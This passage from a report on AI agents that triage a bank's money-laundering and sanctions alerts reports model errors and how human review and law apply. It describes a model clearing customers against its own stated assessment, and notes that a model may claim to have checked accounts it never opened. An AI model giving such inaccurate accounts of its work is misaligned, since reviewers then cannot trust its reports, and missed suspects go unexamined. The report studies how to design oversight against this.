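| Reviewer | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened | Listed people missed, out of 1,097 | Most common reason for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 0 | None |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 21 | Treated a small date discrepancy as a conflict |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 24 | Cleared the alert against its own assessment |
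| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 17 | Treated a spelling or word-order variant as a different name |

The models saved investigators a lot of work and missed about 2% of the listed people. Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass the safety test if it missed at most two percentage points more than the rule, and all three models passed. He then found that 21 of the test customers had dates that really conflicted with the list, so the rule had been right to clear them. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and every model failed the test. The models were mid-sized and ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger ones may do better.

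Qwen's errors are the most awkward for a bank that relies on human review. In 17 of its 24 misses, the model correctly classified the name and date as compatible with the list but still cleared the customer. An analyst who read only the explanation would find nothing wrong.

Huyut suggests using a rule to compare the dates and a model only to compare the names, though he did not test this combination. He also recommends that people review the alerts a model proposes to clear, not those it escalates. Aldmoor should do the same with its triage agent, because an investigator will look at escalated alerts anyway, while a wrongly closed alert may never be reviewed again.

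### Errors of statement and errors of omission

An error of statement is a false claim, such as a deposit total of $41,000 when the records add up to $14,000. An error of omission is a relevant fact that the agent leaves out. Source links help an analyst catch false claims by checking them against the records, but the agent gives no link for a fact it leaves out.

Good citations can therefore accompany bad recommendations. Torres and colleagues tested their triage system on artificial alerts and transactions. They found that 98% of the system's citations pointed to evidence it had received, and 88% of the sentences in its explanations matched the evidence they cited. But the system escalated only 75% of the suspicious alerts. At that rate, Aldmoor's agent would fail to escalate 125 of the 500. Omissions may not explain all of these misses, but checking the links alone would not have found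 them.

Medical researchers have studied omissions more closely. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that evaluations now find omission to be the most common failure when language models summarise patient records. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second model can catch omissions. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single planted error. A model then read the consultation transcript and scored both notes.

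Across eight versions of this check, the model gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact. For omissions, it did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several runs didn't help much. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the two best methods still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the correct ones.

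People seem to have less trouble catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught them about as often as factual errors. Aldmoor could therefore have an analyst check a sample of cases from the original records, without relying on the agent's summary.

Missing facts are harder to detect in a bank's money-laundering investigation than in a clinic's consultation. A consultation has one transcript that should contain all the facts, but an investigation has no fixed set of records, because any account may lead to others. A checker that compares the agent's summary with the material the agent read cannot detect facts missing from the summary because the agent never opened the relevant account. *AMLBench* (2026) describes this failure in an agent that traced stolen cryptocurrency. In the largest cases, most of the transfers it submitted were correct, but it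 had looked at only a small fraction of the relevant ones.

### An alert with a missing account

Suppose one of Aldmoor's alerts concerns a bakery. It usually deposits about $23,000 in cash a month, but in June it deposited $45,000. The agent reads the profile and the transaction history and recommends closing the alert, for these reasons:

- The bakery told the bank in May that it was opening a second shop.
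- Its cash deposits also rose last June.
- It made no payments abroad.
- Its four payments to the owner, $22,000 in total, all had the reference "repayment of director's loan".

The analyst opens all four links, and each record matches the claim. Closing the alert seems right.

The owner also has a personal account at Aldmoor, under a separate customer number. The agent did not view that account because its access covers only the customer named in the alert. The four payments arrived in the personal account, and on each of those days the owner wired almost the same amount abroad to the two-month-old company that also received the landscaping company's money.

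An analyst who sees that account should escalate the alert, and the bank will probably file a report. The agent made no false statement. The bakery didn't pay anyone abroad, and the reference on the payments did mention a loan. Checking the same four links more carefully would not have changed the outcome.

### What a recommendation record should contain

The analyst would have had a better chance if the recommendation had included what the agent did not look at. Torres and colleagues already require their system to separate supporting evidence from contradicting or missing evidence, and to list unknowns and next steps. A record for Aldmoor could look like this:

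| Field | Contents | Bakery alert |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | One outcome | Close |
| Evidence for | Claims that support the outcome, each with a link | Second shop; similar rise last June |
| Evidence against | Claims that point to another outcome, each with a link | Cash deposits almost doubled; $22,000 went to the owner |
| Sources searched | Every lookup, with the accounts and dates it covered | Customer profile; business account, last 24 months |
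| Sources unavailable | Relevant sources the agent could not or did not open, with the reason | Owner's personal account, outside the access for this case |
| Stated uncertainty | What remains unknown, and what answer would change the proposal | Where the $22,000 went next; escalate if it left the account quickly |

Software should fill in the two source fields from the log of tool calls, because a model can list an account as checked when it never opened it. The software can also list every account the agent didn't read that exchanged more than a set amount with the customer. With a limit of $5,000 a month, the owner's account would appear on the list even if the model had classed it as irrelevant. *AMLBench* proposes similar records of unexplored branches and unfinished queries. It also suggests recording deliberate exclusions, so a reviewer can tell them apart from oversights.

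The evidence fields need their own checks. In Torres and colleagues' system, software rejects citations that don't exist and amounts that don't match the records, and the model has to correct them. The system also removes an important piece of evidence and runs the model again. If the model still relies on the missing evidence, or its reasoning doesn't change as it should, the original explanation was unreliable. The full system passed this test 76% of the time. Huyut proposes a check that needs less computation, which compares the model's individual assessments with its final decision. This check would have caught the 17 customers whom Qwen cleared despite its own assessments.

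An agent's uncertainty is more useful to an analyst as a sentence than as a percentage. The language models in Allen and Hatfield's study gave most of the difficult pairs a score near 0 or near 100. If Aldmoor's agent behaved the same way, almost every proposal would carry a confidence of 95% or more, and an analyst couldn't use the number to decide which alerts need more time. An analyst who reads "I don't know where the $22,000 went" knows what to look up.

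Aldmoor should keep the agent's original record unchanged, alongside any edits and the analyst's decision. If someone later discovers the owner's account, the bank can then tell whether the account was missing from the record or the analyst saw it there and closed the alert anyway.

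## When a recommendation is in effect the decision

The analyst who opened the bakery's four links followed Aldmoor's process, and would still have closed an alert that belonged with an investigator. The case for limiting agents to recommendations runs as follows:

1. The agent will sometimes propose the wrong outcome.
2. A person reviews each proposal before it takes effect.
3. The person notices the wrong proposals and overrules them.
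4. So the agent's wrong proposals do no harm.

Agents make errors. There may be no person reviewing their proposals, for instance if another program adopts them, but a bank can check for that. It is much harder to establish that a reviewer notices the errors. The reviewer needs the evidence, time to look at it, a reason to look, and the confidence to overrule a system that is usually right. The bakery's analyst had confidence and perhaps time, but not the evidence.

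Whether a recommendation is in effect the decision depends on how often reviewers catch the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent wrongly proposes closing ten alerts a month. If reviewers catch nine of them, one suspicious customer is missed. If they catch only one, nine are missed, and the bank would get almost the same result by letting the agent close alerts itself. The agent's proposal is then in effect the decision, even though a person approves it.

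### The SCHUFA judgment and Article 22

European courts have dealt with a similar question in consumer credit. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, explains that the article is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they have never invoked it.

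A firm might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the software's output. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay and sends this score to banks, which decide whether to lend. A bank refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

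The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. One reason, according to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), was that the German court had described a poor score as leading to refusal "in almost all cases". The other was a gap in protection. A person subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about its logic, and Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that firms could circumvent Article 22 if the score counted as merely preparatory. The Court then sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

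Suppose Aldmoor operates in the EU and its agent proposes closing the bakery owner's personal account. If staff almost always follow such proposals, the owner could argue that the agent made the decision. The argument about a gap in protection is weaker here, because the owner can demand an explanation from the same bank that runs the agent. But the factual argument still applies, and it depends on what staff do with the proposals, regardless of what the bank calls them.

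Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text among the member states that appeared to drop the amendment. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists changes in that position to the rules on pseudonymised data, research and cookies, but none to Article 22. This suggests that the position leaves Article 22 alone, though a news summary can leave things out. The existing Article 22 still applies, as negotiations begin only once the European Parliament has its own position.

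### Article 76 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation

A more specific rule applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624), which EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, publishes in full, allows banks to adopt decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems on three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's customer due diligence rules, which cover identifying and monitoring customers.
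- Certain decisions are subject to "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

The human-intervention condition covers decisions to start, refuse or continue a relationship with a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to increase or decrease the checks on a customer. It doesn't list closing an alert, but if Aldmoor's software automatically lowered a customer's risk rating after each closure, and the lower rating meant fewer checks, the condition would arguably cover the closure.

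Nonnemann explains in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that the regulation supplements the GDPR rather than creating a separate data protection regime. Both laws therefore mainly help customers whom a bank treats badly. They help less when Aldmoor wrongly closes an alert about a money launderer, who has no reason to complain.

Other articles of the regulation require a bank to report when it has reasonable grounds to suspect crime, and to assess transactions against any relevant information it knows or possesses. Aldmoor possesses the records of the bakery owner's personal account, so it may not be able to excuse a missed report by saying that the analyst confirmed a summary that left them out. It must also keep a record of each assessment, including the information it considered, even if it files no report, so a supervisor could find out years later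 that nobody checked the personal account.

Article 76 doesn't define "meaningful". The Financial Stability Board's consultation paper offers a usable definition: the people overseeing the AI must have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". With that definition, experiments can help answer the legal question.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes two forms of it, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems the system failed to flag. A bank reviewer can do both at once by accepting a wrong closure recommendation because the agent never mentioned the account that would have contradicted it.

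*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often medical experts gave up a correct judgment after seeing an AI's estimate. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. The study judged each answer by whether it was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of that line 67 times. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38 (about 7% of all assessments).

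The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The experts must therefore have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice, so a bank can't use the figure as the chance that a reviewer will accept a wrong proposal. After filtering, the researchers also had too little data left for their planned statistical tests, so the 7% describes only this one group of experts.

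Effort also affects whether people correct a recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. In a bank, closing an alert, which can let a suspicious customer through, usually takes less work than escalating it, because an escalation needs a written reason and creates a case for someone to investigate.

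The evidence for automation bias is mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that found none. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in three studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias also tested experts on such tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

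This is good news for Aldmoor, whose analysts know their work. But a job can remove the incentive too, for example by rewarding analysts for the number of alerts they clear. None of these experiments tested bank staff, and a typical experiment contains far more wrong advice than a bank's queue. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was wrong in half of the experimental conditions, and someone who expects errors that often has a reason to check every time.

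### One wrong closure in 856

Errors in a good agent's proposals are much rarer. Suppose Aldmoor's agent correctly escalates 490 of the month's 500 suspicious alerts, or 98%, and proposes closing the other 10 along with 8,550 of the 9,500 harmless ones. The analysts who confirm closures then have 8,560 proposals to review, of which one in 856 is wrong.

An analyst who confirms 100 proposals a day meets a wrong one about once every eight or nine working days, and more than half of all working weeks pass without one. Because nobody normally reopens a closed alert, the analyst doesn't find out about the errors they missed. The analyst's experience therefore suggests that checking the agent is a waste of time.

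An analyst who reviews 100 alerts in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, whereas a first look used to take 20. About four analysts could confirm the month's closures at this speed, but about 17 would be needed if each alert still took 20 minutes. Most of the bank's saving therefore comes from less thorough review, so the bank can't claim the full saving and also assume that its analysts check each alert as they used to.

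The other queue holds the 1,440 alerts that the agent escalates, and 490 of them, about one in three, are suspicious. Investigators there keep finding real cases, so they have good reason to stay attentive. This is another reason to follow Huyut's advice and concentrate the bank's checks on proposed closures.

A worse agent would be easier to supervise. If it wrongly proposed closing 125 suspicious alerts, about one in 69 proposed closures would be wrong, and the analyst would see more than one a day. Customers and the public would still be worse off unless the analysts caught over 90% of the errors. Improving the agent reduces the total harm but makes the remaining errors harder for people to find.

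Approval fatigue occurs when people approve a long run of harmless requests and stop paying attention. If an agent asks permission for every lookup and every note, its supervisor will be in the habit of clicking "approve" by the time an important request arrives. A bank should therefore require approval only for actions that could do real damage.

### How to tell whether reviewers catch errors

The Financial Stability Board suggests tracking how often people override an AI, and investigating those who consistently approve its recommendations without changes. This is a sensible place to start, but the approval rate is a very weak measure of review quality when nearly every proposal is right. The table compares four imaginary reviewers, each handling all 8,560 proposals.

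| Reviewer | Agrees with the agent | Wrong closures caught, out of 10 | Correct closures overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Never makes a mistake | 99.9% | 10 | 0 |
| Overrules 1% at random | 99.0% | 0.1 on average | About 86 |
| Catches half the errors, but overrules 1% of correct closures | 98.9% | 5 | About 86 |

A perfect reviewer would rarely overrule the agent, so overrule rates would barely distinguish them from a reviewer who approves everything. The rates would also barely distinguish a reviewer who overrules at random from one who catches half the errors. The useful reviewer in the last row overrules the agent about 91 times and is right only five times, so a manager who judged reviewers by how often their overrules proved correct would discourage the reviewer the bank needs.

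The SCHUFA test has a similar weakness. Staff who follow an agent in "almost all cases" might not be checking its proposals, or they might be checking every one and finding that the agent is usually right. A bank that wants to show meaningful intervention needs to know how often its reviewers catch errors.

A bank can use planted test cases to measure automation bias in its own staff. Aldmoor takes old alerts that ended in a suspicious activity report, attaches a proposal to close each one, and mixes them into the queue. Because the bank knows in advance that these proposals are wrong, it can count how often reviewers accept them. Software cancels any closure of a planted case before it reaches the official record.

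With one planted case per analyst per day, four analysts would see 84 in a month. If they caught 60, the team's catch rate would be 71%, give or take ten percentage points. A single analyst who caught 15 of 21 could have a true rate anywhere from roughly 48% to 89%, so Aldmoor shouldn't rank individuals on a month's results.

The result depends on which cases the bank plants. An alert like the landscaping company's is easy to catch and would make every analyst look attentive. Some planted proposals should resemble the bakery's, in which the statements are true but an account is missing. Planted cases may also make analysts more attentive, but the experiments above don't show whether they do. Planted cases could even cause the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's good advice. One planted error per 100 proposals makes the agent look almost ten times less reliable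 than it is, and every harmless alert that an analyst escalates as a result takes up an investigator's time.

### Ways to improve the review

Aldmoor could hide the agent's proposal until the analyst has entered an outcome. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* formed their own estimates before they saw the AI's, and wrong advice still led them to change 38 correct judgments. So judging first doesn't remove the recommendation's influence, though these figures can't show whether more experts would have gone wrong if they had seen the advice from the start. Judging first also lets the bank keep the analyst's original answer and see how often the agent changed it, for better or worse. But an independent judgment takes the full 20 minutes, so Aldmoor can do this only for some of its alerts.

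A second review of a random sample takes less time but catches few errors. If Aldmoor re-checked 5% of proposed closures, a colleague would spend about 143 hours on 428 alerts, with a 60% chance that the sample contained none of the month's ten errors. Over many months, random sampling gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but it does little to protect the bank in any one month.

A targeted sample could find more errors. Suppose Aldmoor finds from the log of tool calls that in 500 of the proposed closures the agent never opened an account that exchanged large sums with the customer, and suppose five of the ten errors are among those 500. The second reviewer could catch up to five errors by re-checking them, while a random sample of the same size would contain fewer than one on average. Aldmoor would still need some random checks, because errors of an unexpected kind would not be in the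 targeted group.

The second reviewer should start from the original records, without seeing the proposal or the first reviewer's answer. The EU AI Act requires at least two people to confirm certain AI identifications of individuals before anyone acts on them, and a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu says they must do so "separately". If two analysts each caught half the errors independently, together they would catch three quarters. But both would miss the owner's transfers if they read the same summary of the bakery's account.

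Giving analysts more time may help less than expected. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned correct judgments after wrong advice at about the same rate with and without time pressure, although their errors were larger under pressure. An analyst who has 20 minutes but no reason to doubt the agent may spend the time on something else. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests a cheaper change, which is to make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. If closing an alert takes one click and escalating it takes a page of explanation, Aldmoor should let the analyst escalate with a single sentence and leave the rest to the investigator. A daily cap on confirmations is still sensible, because nobody can examine a customer's history properly in five minutes. Aldmoor could set the cap by raising the workload gradually and watching when the catch rate on planted cases starts to fall.

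According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the Financial Stability Board accepts in its consultation paper that checking every step an agent takes is impractical, because an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error at any of them. For agents, the Board points to "human-in-command" oversight, in which people set the boundaries and watch the results instead of approving each decision. This spares reviewers a task they can't do well, but the boundaries then have to prevent the harm that individual approvals were meant to prevent.

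### What an imperfect review still adds

A defender of recommendation-only tools can accept all this and still argue that an imperfect review is worth having, because it makes a named person accountable for each closure and gives the bank a chance to stop the process when something goes wrong.

Analysts have a real chance to stop a faulty agent when its errors are frequent or easy to see. Suppose an update causes the agent to ignore all payments abroad, and one in ten of its proposed closures is now wrong. An analyst who confirms 100 a day would have about ten chances to notice on the first day, and wouldn't need to catch every error to become suspicious. Review also slows the damage, because four analysts can confirm only about 400 closures a day, while an agent acting alone might close the whole month's queue in hours. But analysts must be able to pause the queue, not just reject one proposal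 at a time.

Review adds much less protection against the ten plausible errors among 8,560 proposals. The bank may still be better off than before it had an agent, depending on how many suspicious alerts its analysts used to close by mistake.

Accountability depends on what the reviewer could have done. An analyst who can see the relevant records, has time to read them and suffers no penalty for escalating can fairly be held responsible for a careless closure. If Aldmoor gives the same analyst five minutes, a summary without the owner's account and a target of 100 closures a day, the analyst's name on the record mostly protects whoever designed the job. The manager who set the target and approved the summary should then be held responsible for a mistaken closure.

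The reply also fails if the bank uses the review as a reason to drop other checks. Aldmoor's team leader already re-checks a sample of closed alerts. If the bank ended those checks because "a person approves every closure", it could miss more suspicious customers than a bank that let its agent close alerts alone and regularly checked the results against the original records.

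## Authority to close a case

Aldmoor's "close alert" tool is one of the most consequential tools the bank could give its agent, even though it moves no money and changes only one field in a case file, which an administrator can change back. A closure ends the bank's examination of a customer, and if the closure was wrong, usually nothing happens afterwards to show it.

### Wrong closures and wrong escalations

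If the agent wrongly closes the landscaping company's alert, neither the owner nor the bank has reason to question the decision. The next analyst who opens the customer's profile may take the resolved alert as a sign that the business is sound. Reopening the alert later corrects the file but doesn't recover money that has gone abroad.

If the agent wrongly escalates an alert, an investigator opens the file, finds nothing and closes it. The bank loses some hours but learns of the mistake. An innocent customer may have to answer intrusive questions or wait for a payment, and can complain. One customer complained to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service about how long Starling Bank had blocked an account during a fraud investigation. The ombudsman rejected the complaint, but the bank still had to justify the delay to an outsider. Complaints will therefore mostly be about wrong escalations, so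 a bank that adjusts its agent in response to them will push it towards closing more alerts.

Wrong closures can stay hidden for years. The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026) describes a Bank of America monitoring system that scored alerts, grouped them by customer, and opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. The bank did not investigate most groups below that threshold, which had nearly the same effect as closing them. When it tested groups just below the threshold, 38% to 45% of them led to a suspicious activity report. The bank kept the threshold until December 2023. A review of old groups then found nearly 8,900 missed reports, covering almost $4 billion of activity.

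US authorities fined the bank more than $1.21 billion in October 2026 for this and other failures. Its brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, used the same system and threshold. According to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026), Merrill's own analyses had shown by April 2020 that some of the ignored groups needed reports. The system used fixed scores, not an AI agent, but an agent with authority to close cases could leave the same kind of gap.

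### Reporting duties in the US and UK

FinCEN (2025), the Treasury agency that receives suspicious activity reports, issued the current US guidance jointly with four banking regulators as answers to common questions. A bank must report activity of at least $5,000 if, among other grounds, the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that someone designed the activity to evade reporting rules. One of those rules requires banks to report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day. Splitting deposits to stay below that amount is illegal, but FinCEN says that a deposit near $10,000 doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report.

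The eleven deposits by Aldmoor's landscaping company would therefore not be enough on their own to justify suspicion. The bank has reason to suspect the company because the deposits also total three times its declared turnover and most of the money went to a two-month-old company abroad. An agent that looked only at the deposits could apply the guidance correctly and still close an alert that the bank had to report.

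The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it can't identify a suspect, it has up to 60. FinCEN's answers don't address whether an agent's finding counts as detection by the bank. Aldmoor should assume that it does, because the log will show the date the agent found each fact. If the log lists the transfers abroad and the agent closes the alert anyway, the bank will struggle to argue that it didn't have the information. Gilfix and Gicqueau warn in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that in lawsuits over the financial abuse of older customers, recorded alerts and review decisions may similarly shape disputes about what a bank knew.

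FinCEN also confirmed that banks do not have to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to. The industry had complained of an "increasingly onerous" burden, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. The advice in another Mondaq commentary is still to keep a record. This is a small burden for an agent, since software can save the evidence and the reason with every closure. Aldmoor will need those records if it later has to find every alert that the agent closed for the same bad reason. The EU regulation discussed earlier requires such records.

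In the UK, the main duty comes from the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which requires staff of banks and other regulated firms to report when they know or suspect money laundering, or have reasonable grounds to. The duty has no $5,000 minimum and no 30-day allowance. Staff report to the firm's nominated officer, who must pass on reports that meet the test to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. An individual who fails to report can be committing a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. If an agent closes an alert that no employee has read, it isn't obvious which individual had grounds for suspicion, though the firm can still face action over its controls.

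### Sanctions breaches

Sanctions law is less forgiving. In the US, civil liability is strict, so a bank can owe a penalty for a prohibited payment even if nobody there knew or had reason to know it was prohibited. The UK has applied the same standard to civil penalties since June 2022. Criminal liability in both countries requires more than an innocent mistake.

Bank of America's penalty included an $11.6 million settlement over 475 apparent sanctions violations. Asianet Newsable's *BofA Fined $1.2B By US Treasury For Violating Anti-Money Laundering Laws* attributes them to technical bugs, badly calibrated screening software and human error.

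A low average error rate is therefore a weaker defence for closing a sanctions alert than for closing a money-laundering alert. With money laundering, the bank can argue that it investigated properly and had no reason to suspect the customer. If an agent wrongly clears a sanctions match and the bank then makes a prohibited payment, a good investigation may reduce the penalty, but the bank has still breached sanctions. The three models in Huyut's experiment missed about 2% of listed people, which is too many for a bank to let them clear sanctions alerts alone.

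### Filing a report as a separate tool

Closing an alert and filing a report need separate permissions because mistakes in each harm different people. A designer might combine them in one "resolve case" tool because they are opposite outcomes. But wrongly closing an alert helps a criminal, while wrongly filing a report names an innocent customer to the authorities. The bank can correct the report later, but the authorities will already have the customer's name.

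A wrong report can also go unnoticed, just as a wrong closure can. The bank must keep the report secret, so the customer can't point out the mistake. An attacker could exploit this by planting invoices that make a competitor look like a money launderer.

An agent that can file reports might also file too many. In the earlier example, Aldmoor's agent escalated 1,440 alerts, of which 950 were harmless. If it had filed a report on every alert it escalated, about two thirds of the reports would have concerned innocent customers. US law generally protects banks from lawsuits over these reports, so a bank has little financial reason to file fewer. However, when FinCEN released the 2025 guidance, the Treasury said it wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

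Automating the filing would also save Aldmoor very little staff time. If the reporting officer spent 20 minutes on each of about 490 drafts a month, the work would take 163 hours, roughly one person's job. Automating closures would save far more time, because the bank has about 19 harmless alerts for every suspicious one.

### Why a bank might let an agent close alerts

Aldmoor's analysts spend most of their time confirming that alerts are harmless, while suspicious ones wait in the same queue. Suppose the analysts can handle 8,000 of the 10,000 alerts that arrive each month, and the other 2,000 join a backlog. After six months the backlog holds 12,000 alerts, about 600 of them suspicious. If the analysts review alerts in the order they arrive, a new alert waits six weeks before anyone opens it. An agent that closed 2,000 harmless alerts a month would stop the backlog from growing.

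An agent can also apply the same written policy to every alert, whereas two analysts may treat the same cash deposits differently because one is more experienced or has a target to meet. But Qwen repeatedly cleared customers against its own assessment, so a written policy doesn't guarantee consistent decisions.

Another argument is that assisting investigators isn't enough. McKinsey puts the gain at 15% to 20% for tools that assist investigators and 200% to 2,000% for agents that handle whole cases. It says one person can typically supervise 20 or more agents, with people handling only the most complex exceptions, usually less than 15% to 20% of the total.

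The top of that range, a 2,000% gain, is hard to reconcile with the advice. If people still handled 15% of cases at their usual speed, output per person could rise by at most about 570%. A 2,000% gain would require people to do less than 5% of the original work, and complex exceptions take longer than average. Even the bottom of the range, a tripling of output, is far more than 15% to 20%. However, these figures come from McKinsey's own experience with clients and don't include the cost of missed cases.

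Other sellers claim that assistance alone can save much more. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, Madhu Nadig, co-founder of the compliance software company Flagright, says agents that investigate in advance can cut an analyst's time from about five minutes an alert to perhaps one. That would save 80% of the analyst's time without giving the agent authority to close alerts. Flagright also offers agents that close low-risk alerts on their own, which Nadig says could clear a backlog of 100,000 in minutes. If Nadig's figure for assisted review held at Aldmoor, analysts could confirm all 10,000 alerts in 167 hours. Letting the agent close them would therefore save at most one more person's work. But an analyst who spends one minute on an alert is unlikely to find an account that the agent left out.

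Designs that keep the decision with a person, such as the FIS agent, have the same trade-off, because the person's confirmation protects the bank less the more time it saves.

Bank of America's case can support either side. Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026) treats it as a warning against relying too much on automated monitoring. However, managers chose the threshold, and the bank expected that lowering it would double investigations and require about 750 more staff. In a 2024 order, the OCC, the regulator of US national banks, criticised both the thresholds and the shortage of investigators. An agent that read every group below the threshold would have been better than no review, even if it had missed some.

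### Starling Bank's 17-second investigator

Starling, the UK bank in the ombudsman's case, appears to have given an agent more authority than FIS does. The Paypers reported in October 2026 that Starling's agent investigates a transaction-monitoring alert, writes the audit trail and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. The agent is part of the bank's core system, so it can read account history and live data without waiting for other systems.

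It isn't clear whether the agent's closures take effect immediately or only after an analyst confirms them. Starling has not disclosed how much people review the decisions, or whether the agent uses another company's language model. It also hasn't published alert volumes, false-positive rates or how long investigations took before it introduced the agent.

Bernadette Smith, Starling's chief customer and banking officer, expects financial-crime compliance to depend on agents like this rather than on larger teams of analysts. Her prediction suggests the bank wants to limit human review, but it is about the industry and doesn't describe how Starling handles alerts today. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Artificial Intelligence for Everybody* (2026), which introduces a podcast with Starling's head of AI advocacy, describes the aim as AI that isn't "a distant, opaque tool". Publishing the share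 of closures that people review, and how many suspicious alerts the agent misses, would help make the agent less opaque.

A careless agent can also finish in 17 seconds, so the speed is little evidence of quality. It does mean that errors could accumulate quickly, since one copy of the agent would get through Aldmoor's 10,000 alerts in about 47 hours. But if an analyst then spent five minutes confirming each one, the agent's speed would make almost no difference to the total time.

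Starling has good reason to automate. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it about £29 million in 2024, finding that its financial-crime controls had not kept up as it grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. According to The Paypers, Starling screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list until early 2023 and had no formal method for testing and calibrating its screening systems, though the bank may have fixed this since. These failures show why an agent that closes alerts needs the same kind of testing.

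### Ten misses against 25

Suppose Aldmoor's agent misses 2% of the month's 500 suspicious alerts, or 10, and its analysts, working without the agent, miss 5%, or 25. The bank would then catch 180 more suspicious customers a year by letting the agent close alerts. A bank that kept the analysts simply because they are human would have to justify the extra misses.

But Aldmoor would first have to establish that the rates are right. It needs a set of alerts that experienced investigators have examined again from the original records, including alerts that analysts closed. Testing only on old alerts that led to a suspicious activity report can't show how many suspicious alerts the analysts missed, or whether the agent would have caught them, because analysts caught every alert in that group. The set also needs to include many suspicious alerts. With 200, the agent would be expected to miss 4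 and the analysts 10, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Even if the rates are right, an average doesn't show whether the errors share a cause. Analysts miss alerts for different reasons. One is tired, another doesn't recognise a company name, and a third trusts a letter from the customer. An agent may miss all ten of its alerts for the same reason, such as never opening the owner's personal account. It will then repeat the mistake next month on every customer who uses the same method.

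Suppose a money launderer runs one scheme through several companies, and each company triggers an alert. The table shows the chance that the bank misses every alert, assuming that analysts make independent errors and that the agent always treats the same scheme the same way.

| Alerts about the same scheme | Analysts miss all of them | Agent misses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
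| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 50 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 50 |

The agent is better at judging a single alert, but the analysts are much more likely to catch a scheme that keeps coming back. A launderer can also experiment by opening a few accounts, trying a different pattern in each and expanding the one that draws no questions. The 1-in-50 chance applies only if launderers choose their schemes without learning from the results, so the true risk could be much higher.

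Both assumptions behind the table are too simple. Analysts share training, procedures and sometimes a misleading summary, so their errors are partly related. A language model may also give different answers to similar alerts. People can create shared errors without an agent, as Bank of America's managers did with one threshold. But a bank that moves from many analysts to one agent will usually have fewer independent chances to notice a given scheme. A second copy of the agent would add little because it would probably have the same weakness.

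The average is therefore a good reason to use the agent, but the risk of shared errors is a reason not to let it close every type of alert without other checks.

### Closing only narrow types of alert

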